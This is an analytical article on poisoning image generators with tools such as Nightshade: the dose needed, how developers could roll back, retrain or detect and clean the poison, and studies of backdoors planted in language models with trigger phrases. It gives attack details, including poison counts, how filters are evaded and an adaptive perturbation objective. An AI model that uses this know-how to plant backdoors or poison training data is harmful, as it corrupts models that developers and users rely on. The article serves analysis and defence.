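Within each type of poison, usable pictures became rarer as difficulty rose, as the theory predicts. The measure works less well across types. Nightshade images for 500 concepts produced a lower difficulty than mislabelled images for 100, yet did more damage. A likely reason is that the researchers calculated difficulty with CLIP. Nightshade's perturbations change CLIP's encodings much less than an image generator's, so the measure misses much of what the poisoned model learns from. The fit was also imperfect for a model trained from scratch, whose share of usable pictures stayed at about 47% between 250 and 500 poisoned concepts while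 difficulty kept rising.

The number of poisoned concepts also may not matter in itself. In the main experiments, each extra concept added 40 poison images, so the number of concepts and the amount of poison rose together. A test on CIFAR10, a collection of tiny pictures in only ten classes, helps to separate the two. The researchers poisoned eight of the ten classes, which made about a third of the training data false, and 87% of the pictures generated for the two clean classes were still correct. A large amount of poison didn't cause a general collapse when there were few concepts to confuse. The evidence is thin, however, because accuracy varied a lot from class to class, and the clean classes had done worse when only two classes were poisoned.

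ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, did show a collapse. After an update that poisoned 100 classes, the share of correct pictures for the untouched classes fell from about 74% to 19%. However, the update covered only those 100 classes, so all 5,000 of its captions were false. When half of the classes in the update were poisoned, 57% of pictures for the untouched classes were correct.

The theory also concerns cross-attention inside a U-Net. These whole-model tests used only models of that generation or older, so the results can't be applied directly to FLUX and other transformer-based generators.

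### How large the dose was

Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 images each takes 25,000 poison images. In the main text, Shan and colleagues put the clean part of each update at 100,000 images, which would make the poison a fifth of the total. Their appendix gives 50,000, which would make it a third. For 500 concepts, the share would be a third or a half. A developer who adds small batches of new data from a few art sites might conceivably collect that high a share of poison, but it is hard to imagine in a broad sample of the web.

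The model trained from scratch failed at a lower share of poison. Its training data combined a million clean images with 50,000 poison images spread across 500 concepts, so a little under 5% of it was poison. Even that share would mean about 30 million poison images in a dataset of 600 million, the scale of a real base model.

The 2% ratio of poison images to related clean ones gives another way to estimate the dose. Shan and colleagues published the share of LAION-Aesthetic's 600 million images that relate to several common concepts, so the calculation is simple.

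| Concept | Share of dataset, with related concepts | Related images | Poison images at 2% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alien | 0.012% | 72,000 | 1,440 |
| Anime | 0.036% | 216,000 | 4,320 |
| Dragon | 0.104% | 624,000 | 12,480 |
| Night | 1.69% | 10.1 million | 203,000 |
| Portrait | 3.28% | 19.7 million | 394,000 |

By this estimate, poisoning "dragon" in a base model would take about 12,500 images. Nightshade took 94 seconds per image on a single graphics card in the researchers' tests, so one card could generate them all in about two weeks. Getting them into the dataset is harder. Shan and colleagues expect that developers will never collect a large portion of the poisoned images that people post. And if artists acting separately turn dragons into different things, their images will partly cancel each other out, just as varied clean images do.

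Poisoning 500 concepts as common as "dragon" would take about 6 million images, or 1% of the dataset. The poisoned share in the from-scratch experiment implies 30 million, five times as many, which suggests how rough these estimates are.

The 2% relation comes from one small model, trained on 2,260 related clean images for a typical concept. "Dragon" has about 276 times as many in LAION-Aesthetic, far outside the range anyone tested. A much larger network might need more poison, because it has the capacity to learn both dragons and whatever the poison shows. It might also need less, because larger networks tend to learn from fewer examples.

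The relation already fails for updates to existing models. Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd had learned each targeted concept from an average of 986,000 clean images. Two percent of that is nearly 20,000, yet about 100 Nightshade images were enough to corrupt a concept. The poison was in the most recent training data, which contained far fewer clean images.

### The 250-document result for language models

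Another result seems to contradict the idea that the dose must grow with the dataset. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that 250 documents could poison language models of very different sizes. The study was a collaboration between the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research center.

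The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document began with an ordinary passage, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random word fragments. They wanted the models to write gibberish when the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise.

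They measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and treated an increase of 50 as a sign of noticeable gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

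This doesn't mean that 250 pictures could ruin a large image generator. A trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in clean text, so the model learns almost nothing about what should follow it, however much clean text is added. But "dragon" appears in many clean captions, and their number grows with the dataset. If poison mainly has to outweigh clean examples of the same thing, a fixed number of poisoned examples can be enough for a meaningless phrase, while a common word needs more as the dataset grows.

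A hidden backdoor is also of little use to a poisoner who wants to deter scraping, because deterrence requires damage that paying users encounter with everyday prompts. Anthropic cautioned that the result concerns simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behavior.

Still, the study is good evidence that a larger dataset doesn't automatically dilute poison. The closest parallel in an image generator may be a prompt with almost no matching clean images, such as the name of a little-known artist. A small, fixed number of poison images might corrupt that prompt however large the rest of the dataset is. Souly and colleagues tested only text, so this is a guess.

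### Evidence from models in public use

Every failure described above happened in a model that researchers had poisoned themselves. Shan and colleagues mention talks with several companies that wanted to use Nightshade on their own images, but they report no damage to a model in public use. Nightshade's download figures are also a poor measure of dose, because nobody can tell from them how many people posted treated pictures, which concepts they targeted or whether a developer collected the pictures.

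A whole-model failure would probably never reach the public. Developers routinely check alignment scores and FID, and they would not release a new version that scored worse than a model from 2017. They would also have little reason to announce the problem, so the lack of a visibly broken commercial generator is weak evidence that poisoning has had no effect.

A single ruined concept could more easily get past the developer's tests, because it hardly affects average scores. Even then, an outsider would have difficulty proving the cause. A model may draw dragons badly because someone poisoned the word, or because its training data had too few dragons or poor captions for them. To tell these causes apart, an investigator would need the training data and, ideally, a second copy of the model trained without the suspected images.

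## What repair means: rollback, retraining and further training

A developer who finds that poisoned images caused a model to draw dragons badly still has to decide what would count as repairing the model. Blocking the word "dragon" in prompts hides the fault without changing the model.

### Three tests of a repair

A repaired model should generate the poisoned concept correctly again, and everything else as well as it did before. The repair should also cost much less than training a new model, since otherwise the developer might as well train one.

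In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measure the first two requirements for image classifiers by recording accuracy separately on the inputs that the bad data affected and on all other inputs. They compare the repaired model with one trained from scratch on the same data without any of the bad examples. They suggest that a repair could pass if it reaches 90% of that model's accuracy on the affected inputs.

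A reasonable target for a repaired image generator is the failure rate of a clean model, which was under 8% in the Nightshade experiments. If someone poisoned "dog", the developer should also test "puppy", "husky" and "wolf". A person should look at the pictures as well, because automated labels miss malformed dogs.

### The argument that only an older version will do

Shan and colleagues write that once trained on poison, "models have few alternatives beyond regressing to an older model version." Their case rests on three claims from different parts of the Nightshade paper:

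- Developers can't find all the poison, because any filter has to work on millions or billions of images and misses too much.
- Further training on clean data doesn't wash the damage out.
- Unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of particular examples from a finished model, is impractical for models this large.

Each claim rules out one kind of repair. If developers can't find the poison, they can't retrain without it. If further training on clean data doesn't undo the poison's effects, they can't rely on routine updates to fix the model. And if unlearning doesn't scale, they can't remove the damage directly. Shan and colleagues tested the first two claims experimentally but relied on earlier literature for the third.

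Nightshade would be a weak deterrent if a developer could repair a poisoned model in an afternoon. Even if all three claims are true, they don't show that poisoned models can't be repaired, because going back to an older version is a repair, provided that a suitable version exists.

### Rollback

Rollback means restoring a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before it was trained on poisoned data. The restored model generates images exactly as it did when the copy was saved. Restoring it takes almost no computing, but the developer loses whatever the model has learned since then.

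That loss would have been small in the Nightshade experiments. The updates contained at most 100,000 clean images, while two of the three existing models had originally been trained on about 600 million. A company that adapts a public model can download the original again. But if a developer has spent months on its latest version and is already selling it, rolling back could mean withdrawing a product.

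Rollback also doesn't make the new data usable. Repeating the update with the same pictures would poison the model again, so the developer has to clean the batch or do without it. Artists who didn't want their work used for training may consider an abandoned batch a success.

A developer can choose a checkpoint by prompting the saved copies for the damaged concept, such as dogs, from newest to oldest, until one has a normal failure rate. This takes little compute, but a copy that still draws dogs well may have already learned from a few poison images, and fewer additional ones might then be enough to damage it in the next update.

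Checking when the pictures were downloaded is more reliable. Hardly anyone outside the Chicago group could make Nightshade images before the program's release in January 2024, so a model trained on pictures downloaded before then should be free of them. Using an older dataset isn't enough, because an artist can put a treated picture at an address that LAION-5B listed years ago.

A model trained from scratch on poisoned data has no earlier version to roll back to. The developer may have checkpoints from partway through training, but it is unclear whether they would help. If poison and clean images arrive in random order, an early checkpoint has been trained on fewer of both, but in the same ratio. If the ratio determines the damage, as the Nightshade results suggest for common concepts, every checkpoint is poisoned to some degree. If the absolute number of poison images matters, as Souly and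 colleagues found for trigger phrases in language models, an early enough checkpoint would be clean, but returning to it could mean losing most of the training.

### Retraining without the poison

Shan and colleagues cite a cost of $600,000 for training the first Stable Diffusion, which works out at $4 per GPU hour. Their own small model took eight days to train on one Nvidia A100, which would cost about $770 at the same rate. Retraining a model of that size costs so little that other ways of repairing it are hardly needed. The $600,000 is a past price for one 2022 model, not an estimate of what it costs to train a leading image generator in 2026.

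Retraining only works if the developer removes the poisoned data first. Goel and colleagues tested how much of it the developer has to find. In most of their experiments, they corrupted 1% of the training data for an image classifier. In one version, they added a small white patch to pictures and gave them all the same false label. In another, they swapped labels between two classes, such as maple and oak trees. They then deleted a fraction of the corrupted examples and retrained from scratch. Even when they deleted 80% of the corrupted examples, retraining did not remove the harmful effects.

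The new model learns from whatever poison is left. In the maple and oak test, some of the remaining labels still contradict the correct ones, and nothing marks which ones are wrong. The same would probably happen with Nightshade. If a developer found 80% of 300 poison images, 60 would remain, and Shan and colleagues measured attack success rates of 70% to 80% with only 50. Even 25 noticeably damaged the pictures, and to get below that number the developer would have to find more than 91% of the 300.

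If only one concept is poisoned, the developer could delete every picture whose caption mentions it and buy replacements, instead of searching for the poisoned ones. About 0.1% of captions in LAION-Aesthetic mention "dog", so the developer would lose little data. This works less well if the poisoner also used captions about puppies and wolves, and it becomes impractical when hundreds of concepts are poisoned. The developer would still have to pay for retraining, although after a rollback that might mean repeating just one update.

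A developer might also leave the poisoned images in the training data and retrain with many more clean images of the same concept. The Nightshade results suggest this could help, because the number of poison images needed for a successful attack rose in proportion to the number of related clean images.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) gives a reason for caution about adding clean data, at least with language models. In its experiments, poisoned examples were used to plant a persona that a model was to adopt with the name Michael. With 600 poisoned examples and up to 1,000 clean ones, the persona appeared at most 8.3% of the time. With the same 600 and 20,000 clean examples, it appeared 71.9% of the time in one model and 77.3% in another. Longer training doesn't seem to explain all of this, because the persona was still most common at intermediate shares of poison when the number of training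 steps was held constant. The clean data had to be of the same kind as the poison to have this effect, and general instruction data almost never had it.

A planted persona is more like a backdoor than a corrupted concept. Clean examples with other names may teach the model when not to show the persona, which would help it learn the exact trigger. Diluting the poison with clean data has a better chance of working against Nightshade, because clean pictures of dogs directly contradict the false association that makes dogs look like cats.

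### Further training on random images

Shan and colleagues also tested whether the damage fades if artists stop posting poison and the developer keeps updating the model as usual. They poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 images and then trained it further on random clean images from LAION-5B. The attack success rate fell as they added clean data, but it was still 84% after 200,000 images. In a separate test, 200 fresh poison images gave a success rate of 87% on the same model. On that comparison, training on 200,000 clean images lowered the success rate about as much as cutting the original number of poison images by a little more than half.

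This is the main evidence for the claim that further training doesn't remove the effects of poison, but it is weaker than it looks because very few of the 200,000 images would have shown the damaged concept. The table below estimates the number for several concepts from their frequency in LAION-Aesthetic, assuming that their frequency in LAION-5B is similar.

| Concept | Captions that mention it, out of 200,000 | Including related concepts |
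|---|---:|---:|
| Alien | 17 | 24 |
| Anime | 54 | 72 |
| Fantasy | 80 | 94 |
| Dragon | 98 | 208 |
| Dog | about 200 | – |
| Portrait | 340 | 6,560 |
| Night | 440 | 3,380 |

If the poisoned concept was "dog", the model learned from 500 consistent poison images and then from about 200 varied clean ones. The other 199,800 images taught it little about what a dog looks like. The experiment therefore shows that routine updates on random data repair poisoning poorly, but not what happens when a developer sets out to repair "dog".

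A developer could find clean dog pictures for the repair by searching captions. The 2% ratio implies that repairing the damage from 500 poison images would take 25,000 clean dog pictures, but the ratio is unreliable for updates, so the true number could be much higher or lower. LAION-Aesthetic has about 600,000 captions that mention dogs, and training on 25,000 of those pictures would be a smaller job than the 200,000-image experiment. A developer who sampled at random would have to go through 25 million images to find that many.

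Further training on random clean data worked better against a failure of the whole model. *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* reports a test on a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had been updated with 50,000 images, 20,000 of them poisoned. The researchers trained this copy further on clean images and measured the share of its pictures that matched their prompts.

| Clean images added | All concepts | Untargeted concepts | Targeted concepts |
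|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 56.6% | 54.8% | 58.4% |
| 5,000 | 66.0% | 65.2% | 66.8% |
| 10,000 | 70.2% | 69.2% | 71.2% |
| 20,000 | 71.5% | 73.4% | 69.6% |
| 30,000 | 73.3% | 71.8% | 74.8% |
| Clean model, for comparison | 90% | 90% | – |

The first 5,000 images recovered more than a quarter of the lost accuracy, and 30,000 recovered half. The result may be better partly because this model had learned from only 40 poison images per targeted concept. The type of damage may also have contributed, because if the model has lost its general ability to link words to parts of a picture, almost any correctly captioned image should help restore it.

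The researchers saw diminishing returns after 10,000 images and concluded that going back to the last clean version is probably more efficient. They are surely right for a developer who still has that version. A developer without it would compare further training with starting again, which makes the result look better. Between 10,000 and 30,000 images, accuracy rose by about 1.5 points per 10,000. At that pace, about 110,000 more images would bring the model back to 90%, a tiny fraction of the more than 170 million on which it was first trained. But the gains might stop well short of 90%. The figures for targeted and untargeted concepts move up and down by a point or two, so we can't tell from the table which outcome is more likely.

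### Training on the damaged concept

Research on models that learn from their own output offers a closer test of deliberate repair. In *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse*, Bohacek and Farid (2023) damaged Stable Diffusion 2.1 by training it on faces it had generated. Each round used 900 faces, balanced by age, race and gender, and the model then generated new faces for the next round. By the fifth round, its faces were badly distorted, even when only about 3% of the training pictures were generated and the rest were real photographs. The damage also affected prompts unrelated to portraits, such as a marine biologist diving among sunflowers.

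Bohacek and Farid then took the model trained on a mixture with 25% generated faces and trained it for five more rounds on only real images of faces, the subject that had been damaged. Its FID, which compares generated images with real ones, returned to the original model's level. Its average CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, was 27.3, compared with 35.1 for the original. Bohacek and Farid describe this score as almost recovered, which seems generous for a gap that size. Some faces looked better, while others still had obvious defects. They concluded that the model could recover partially but not entirely.

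This result is a reason not to declare a repair finished just because FID is back to normal. Its implications for Nightshade are less clear, because the captions in this experiment were all true and the model went wrong by amplifying its own small errors over five rounds. A model that Nightshade has trained to draw cats for "dog" can still draw animals well and has learned one false link, which may be easier to correct.

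There are other reasons to think a targeted repair could work. A poisoned model makes a large error on every clean picture of a dog, so training on each picture should change the weights a lot. The repair also comes after the poison. If the 100 or so late poison images that Shan and colleagues used can overturn what a model learned from nearly a million clean ones, later clean images should be able to overturn the poison too.

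A developer could also try to repair a model with Nightshade's own method, by pairing short captions focused on "dog" with typical, similar-looking pictures of dogs from a clean public generator. Shan and colleagues didn't try this, and their experiment with random images doesn't rule it out. A model trained on uniform dogs might lose the ability to draw unusual ones, and the developer would have to check whether "puppy" and "wolf" recovered too.

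### Poison that survives later training

Research on backdoors provides more evidence on how long poison lasts, but the conditions favor the attacker because clean data rarely contains the trigger.

Souly and colleagues tested this with a public language model of 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its training from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase, and it soon did so almost every time. Then they trained it on only clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, and how fast depended on how they had spread the poison through the earlier training. One version of the backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three versions to compare, they didn't try to explain the pattern.

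They also didn't test whether such a backdoor survives post-training, the later stage that turns a language model into a helpful and harmless assistant, and they consider earlier findings on this inconclusive. One earlier study found that backdoors which make a model write gibberish survived, but its models had at most 7 billion parameters. Another found that larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors, but those backdoors had not been planted during the main stage of training. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that persistence varies with the attack and with how people use the model.

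Backdoors in image generators also fade gradually. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) describes an attack that plants several triggers in a text-to-image model, each of which replaces one concept with another. Further fine-tuning lowered the attack's success rate step by step but did not immediately remove the backdoor. The rate fell less with LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. An illustrator or small studio that adapts a poisoned public model with LoRA should therefore expect to inherit much of the poison, and they probably have neither the original training data nor an earlier checkpoint of their own.

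## Finding and cleaning poisoned images

A developer who could find every poisoned image could remove them before training, or retrain the model without them afterwards. Shan and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this for millions or billions of images. To support the point, they made 300 Nightshade images for each targeted concept and measured how many of them several filters caught. They assumed that the developer knows how Nightshade works and has the same public generator that the poisoner used.

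### Filters that look for unusual images

One filter runs a clean model over the dataset and deletes the images with the highest training error, or loss. The loss is high when, for example, the model encodes a picture as a cat but the caption mentions a dog. Shan and colleagues set the cut-off at a 10% false positive rate, so the filter also deleted 10% of the clean images. At that setting, it found 47% of the poisoned images (its recall).

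For a concept with 300 poison images, the filter removes 141 and leaves 159. About 100 are enough to corrupt a concept, so the attack still works. In the experiment, its success rate fell by less than 5%.

The filter does badly because ordinary web data contains many odd pictures and poor captions, which also produce a high loss. Some of these are valuable because they teach a model to draw unusual things. In an update with 100,000 clean images, the developer would delete 10,000 of them to remove 141 poisoned ones. Shan and colleagues also report a precision of 73%, meaning that 73% of the deleted images were poisoned. But precision depends on how much of the data is poisoned, and with these error rates it could reach 73% only if more than a third of the test data was poisoned. In the update above, it would be about 1.4%.

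Another filter checks whether each picture fits its caption, much as LAION's developers did with CLIP. It found 89% of the poison in plain mislabelling attacks at the same false positive rate. If someone posts 300 photographs of cats with captions about dogs, only 33 get through, far fewer than the 500 to 1,000 needed for this attack to work. The filter found only 47% of Nightshade's poison. Shan and colleagues suggest that a model like CLIP captures what a picture shows overall, while an image generator's encoder has to preserve fine detail, so a perturbation that shifts one has little effect on the other. They add that a developer might be able to build a caption-checking model that shares more of the generator's features, but they didn't try it.

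They also looked for outliers among the gradients. An image's gradient is the change that training on it would make to the network's weights. They calculated gradients for a dataset in which 1% of the images were poisoned, then used a standard outlier detector, which learns a boundary around most of the data and flags whatever falls outside. It found less than 32% of the poisoned images. Nightshade images change the weights in nearly the same direction as each other, so searching for tight groups of similar gradients might work better than searching for outliers.

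| Filter, at a 10% false positive rate | Share of poison found | Left over from 300 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Caption alignment, mislabelled images | 89% | 33 |
| Caption alignment, Nightshade images | 47% | 159 |
| High loss, Nightshade images | 47% | 159 |
| Gradient outliers, Nightshade images | under 32% | over 204 |

Running all three filters on Nightshade images could still leave enough poison for the attack to work. If the filters' errors were independent, about 57 of the 300 poison images would get through, and 50 were enough for a success rate of 70% to 80%. The filters would also remove 27% of the clean data.

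A developer could also count how often each concept appears and investigate any sudden increase. To see how much these counts vary naturally, Shan and colleagues repeatedly drew two random samples of 500,000 images from LAION-5B. More than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30% between the two samples. Adding 300 poison images to the training data of their from-scratch model changed the frequency of over 91% of the targeted concepts by less than 30%. A 30% threshold would therefore miss more than 90% of the poisoned concepts and wrongly flag about a fifth of the clean ones.

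That result comes from a training set of a million images, and the method looks more promising for small updates. If LAION-Aesthetic is a fair guide, about 49 captions in a random batch of 100,000 would mention a dragon. Chance would rarely change that number by more than about 15, but 100 Nightshade images would triple it. A developer who noticed could drop every dragon picture in the batch and lose very few clean images. But real updates are seldom random samples, and a batch from a fantasy art site would contain many dragons even if nobody had poisoned it.

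### A detector trained on Nightshade's own output

These filters are all general-purpose. Shan and colleagues assumed that the developer has Nightshade's method, but none of the filters was trained on examples of pictures altered by Nightshade. Since January 2024, anyone has been able to make such examples by running the free program on their own clean pictures and keeping both versions.

LightShed, a detector presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, does this. Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt, the University of Cambridge and the University of Texas at San Antonio built it by training an autoencoder on pairs of clean and treated pictures. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then builds an output from the compressed version. This one learns to output only an estimate of the perturbation, without the picture's content.

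For each new picture $x$, LightShed first reconstructs the perturbation, $\hat\delta$. It then decides whether there is really anything there, using the Shannon entropy of the reconstruction:

$$H(\hat\delta)=-\sum_{v}p_v\log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of points in the reconstruction that have the value $v$. If the autoencoder detects no perturbation, its output is nearly blank, so almost every point has the same value and the entropy is close to zero. A perturbation produces a pattern with many values and a higher entropy. LightShed flags the picture when the entropy passes a threshold, then subtracts the reconstruction to get a cleaned picture, $x-\hat\delta$.

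*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi et al., 2025) reports that the detector found 99.98% of Nightshade images, with no false alarms on clean ones. It also reports that the subtraction effectively removes the poison, and that one trained model can recognize several protection tools, including Glaze.

At that rate, a developer would expect to miss none of 300 poison images. Even if someone had put the 12,500 poisoned dragon images estimated earlier into a base model's training set, the developer would miss only two or three. The main obstacle to retraining in the previous section was having to find more than 91% of the poison. LightShed would remove that obstacle for Nightshade images, and it works just as well on a dataset that has already poisoned a model.

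The absence of false alarms in a test is harder to extend to a whole dataset. If a test on 10,000 clean pictures produced no false alarms, the true rate could still be 0.03%. At that rate, 180,000 clean pictures would be wrongly flagged if all of LAION-Aesthetic's 600 million images were clean. A developer could easily do without them, whereas the filters that Shan and colleagues tested would discard 60 million.

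The developer also has the advantage of acting after the artist. A new version of Nightshade could evade LightShed, but the developer could then run that version and retrain the detector on its output. Pictures already posted keep their original treatment, so an artist who treated a portfolio in 2024 has to hope that no later detector will recognize it.

### Why the perturbation is regular enough to find

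LightShed can reconstruct changes that people can barely see. In their 2025 study of Glaze and Nightshade, Martin and colleagues tried to find out why by examining the perturbations and LightShed's response to them.

They used a Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns, each with its own direction and fineness. A picture's edges and shading make some directions stronger than others, and the researchers found that both tools concentrate their changes along those directions. This helps hide the changes from people, because a faint ripple parallel to an existing edge is hard to notice. But it also makes the changes partly predictable from the picture, and an autoencoder depends on that predictability.

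A small number of channels in LightShed's second and third layers responded strongly to treated pictures. The same channels responded across different pictures and styles, so the detector seems to have learned a few stable signs of treatment.

The researchers also tried to show that the perturbations follow the shapes in a picture. They blacked out one patch of the clean version at a time and measured how much the result differed from the treated version. This is weak evidence, because most of the difference from a black patch is the brightness of the picture there, and the maps for both tools looked nearly identical on a smooth cube.

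A test with artificial patterns shows more about LightShed's limits. Martin and colleagues took several kinds of noise, including the patterns that Glaze and Nightshade produce, faded them with masks at eight strengths, and added them to one clean picture. They then ran LightShed on 48 combinations for each kind of noise.

| Noise added to the clean picture | Combinations flagged, out of 48 |
|---|---:|
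| Nightshade followed by Glaze | 48 |
| Nightshade | 45 |
| Plain random noise | 37 |
| Glaze | 24 |
| Random noise enlarged four times | 0 |

These were faded fragments on a single picture, so the numbers don't contradict the 99.98% for whole treated images. But they suggest that following the Chicago group's advice to apply both tools makes a picture easier to detect. LightShed never flagged the enlarged noise, which is unlike anything in its training data, so a poisoning tool with an unfamiliar pattern might also go undetected. It flagged plain random noise, which is harmless to models, 37 times. Grainy photographs or scans of rough paper might cause some false alarms too, although Foerster and colleagues found none among their clean pictures.

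### Cleaning without examples of the poison

Other methods try to clean a picture without first learning what a particular tool does to it. Researchers have mostly tested these on Glaze, because someone who wants to imitate one artist has the strongest reason to clean that artist's pictures.

When an image generator's encoder compresses an ordinary picture and its decoder expands it again, the result looks much like the original. A perturbed picture changes more because the encoder produces a misleading encoding of it. IMPRESS (2023) adjusts the perturbed picture's pixels until encoding and decoding change it little, while keeping it close to the version it started with. According to Martin and colleagues, the method partly suppresses perturbations like Glaze's and recovers some of the artist's style.

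Glaze's developers argued in a technical reply the same year that IMPRESS is less effective when the protection is carefully tuned, or under realistic assumptions about how a copyist collects pictures. Partial recovery might be enough for a hobbyist who wants a rough imitation, but given the dispute, IMPRESS is modest evidence against Glaze and provides little evidence about Nightshade.

GLEAN, from 2024, uses an image-to-image network, which takes one picture and outputs an altered version of it, to strip out Glaze's perturbations.

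Noisy upscaling is simpler, and it has reduced confidence in Glaze more. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, by Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr, describes the method. It adds random noise to the picture, which masks the much weaker perturbation. It then runs the Stable Diffusion Upscaler, a public program that turns a noisy, low-quality picture into a sharp one. The upscaler generates new fine detail based on what it learned about pictures in general, so the new detail doesn't include the perturbation.

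In some conditions, people could not reliably tell the purified results from unprotected ones. The outcome depended a lot on style. A perturbation is more exposed in flat colors than in heavy texture, so an artist who draws clean cartoons has less protection than one who paints in thick strokes. The Chicago group responded to this attack with Glaze 2.1, but the update protects only pictures that artists treat after installing it.

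More recently, *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) proposed using general image-to-image models as cleaners, and used FLUX in one test. The method needs no pairs of clean and treated pictures, so a copyist wouldn't have to train anything. It also means that cleaning tools are likely to improve as image generators do.

Cleaning has to meet different standards for the two Chicago programs. A copyist needs only about 20 usable pictures and can pick the ones that came out best. A developer facing Nightshade has to neutralize nearly all of the poison in a large collection without spoiling the clean images, and processing every picture takes a lot of computing. A detector that takes little computing is therefore very useful, because the developer can clean only the pictures it flags.

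### New captions, and poison aimed at the captioner

Developers can also discard the captions that came with their pictures and generate new ones. This defeats simple mislabelling, because a captioning program will label a picture of a cat "cat" whatever the original caption was.

Recaptioning did little against Nightshade. Shan and colleagues used BLIP, a public captioning model, to write new captions for an entire poisoned dataset. The new captions often still mentioned the poisoned concept or something related, and the attack success rate fell by less than 6%. Captioning models use image features similar to those the alignment filter uses, so both defenses have the same weakness.

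Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), also from the Chicago group, agree in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* that a captioner doesn't stop Nightshade. But they write that clean-label poison made for one model is likely to have little effect on others. The 2023 tests support a less pessimistic view, since the success rate was at least 72% for every pair of models.

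The paper is the source of the attack described earlier, which makes a captioning model describe a statue as a cat. To see how many developers it could affect, the researchers looked up how 13 image generators got their captions. They found no details for three, including SDXL and FLUX. All eight documented models from DALL-E 3 onwards used automatic captions, and six used a captioning model that anyone can download. An attacker can therefore often test the attack on the same captioning model the developer uses.

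The researchers also tested defenses under conditions that favored the attacker, using the four pairs of concepts on which the attack worked best and assuming that the attacker knew the captioner and the defense. In one defense, the developer alters each picture before captioning it, for example by saving it as a JPEG, a compressed format that discards fine detail. The developer then trains on the original picture with the new caption. JPEG compression stopped the basic attack completely.

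Filtering out images that don't match their captions also removed all of this poison, with a false positive rate of 5%. A check on image quality found only 6% of it, and a check on caption quality found 1%. A loss filter found 45%, close to the result for Nightshade, which would leave about 69 of 125 poison images. In the tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 50 poison images gave the attack a success rate of 82%.

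The researchers then built an adaptive attack, designed to defeat the two defenses that worked. It searches for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\text{Dist}\big(\phi(\text{JPEG}(x_r+\delta)),\,\phi(x_t)\big)-\alpha\cdot\text{sim}(x_r+\delta,\,C_t)$$

where no pixel may change by more than a small fixed amount. Here $x_r$ is the picture of a statue, $x_t$ is a picture of a cat, $C_t$ is the cat picture's caption, and $\phi$ is the captioner's image encoder. The first term makes the statue resemble the cat to the captioner even after compression. The second rewards a high CLIP score between the altered statue and the cat's caption, so that the false pair looks correct to the filter, and $\alpha$ sets how much this matters.

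| Change made before captioning | Pictures with the false caption, basic attack | Adaptive attack | Attack success rate after training, basic attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% | 4% | 94% |
| Blurring | 11% | 42% | 9% | 76% |
| Added noise | 26% | 63% | 58% | 86% |

The adaptive attack also cut the share of poison that the caption filter found from 100% to 6%. Because a defense that seems perfect can fail once an attacker adapts to it, LightShed's detection rate and any others measured on existing poisoning tools warrant caution.

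A developer could use several captioners and choose among their captions, as Nvidia did for its SANA model. When the researchers always picked the caption with the highest CLIP score, 99% of the pictures got a false caption, because the attack had raised that score. Picking more randomly lowered the share to 38%, but the attack success rate after training was still 60%.

DiffPure worked much better. This 2022 method adds noise to a picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and the perturbation. Only 1.7% of the adaptive attack's pictures then received the false caption. But the purified pictures lost detail that the captioner needed, and the average fit between captions and original pictures fell from 0.31 to 0.24. Developers usually discard pairs that score below 0.2, so they would lose more than a quarter of the dataset.

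DiffPure is also slow. It took more than 26 days to process 50,000 images on one Nvidia Titan RTX, or about 45 seconds each. Making a Nightshade image took longer, 94 seconds on the same type of card, but the poisoner only has to process the poisoned images, while a developer who can't tell which images are poisoned has to process all of them. At DiffPure's speed, cleaning 600 million images would take a single card over 850 years. Newer cards and methods would cut the time. Newer methods might also reduce the loss of quality, since the purifier in these tests was trained on ImageNet, a collection made for training classifiers.

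LightShed might change this calculation if someone trained it on pictures from the captioning attack. Its training covers tools aimed at image generators, so a developer would need examples of the new perturbations, which are easy to make once an attack is available as a program. For poison made with a private method, the claim that developers can't find all of it is still plausible.

### Poison as a do-not-train mark

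Shan and colleagues write that even if developers could find Nightshade images efficiently, the poison would act as a "do-not-train" filter. Developers would leave the images they detected out of training, which is what an artist who wants to keep a picture out of a model is after. Any poisoned images they missed would still damage the model.

This protects artists only if the developer deletes the pictures that the detector flags, rather than cleaning them and training on them anyway. Hanna Foerster, the first author of the LightShed paper, told the University of Cambridge that artists who use tools like Nightshade are still at risk of having their work used for training without consent.

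LightShed also lets a developer clean an image with little extra computation after detection. It has to reconstruct the perturbation to detect it, so the developer can simply subtract that reconstruction, $\hat\delta$, from the poisoned image.

Whether developers would clean flagged pictures depends on how much they want them. A few thousand flagged pictures add very little to a base model trained on hundreds of millions of images. Deleting them is safer, since it avoids any poison that survives cleaning and any legal trouble over removing a protection, so the mark would probably work in this case. Someone who wants to imitate a particular illustrator has more reason to clean the pictures, as does a company that wants a style few artists work in, because they need those specific pictures.

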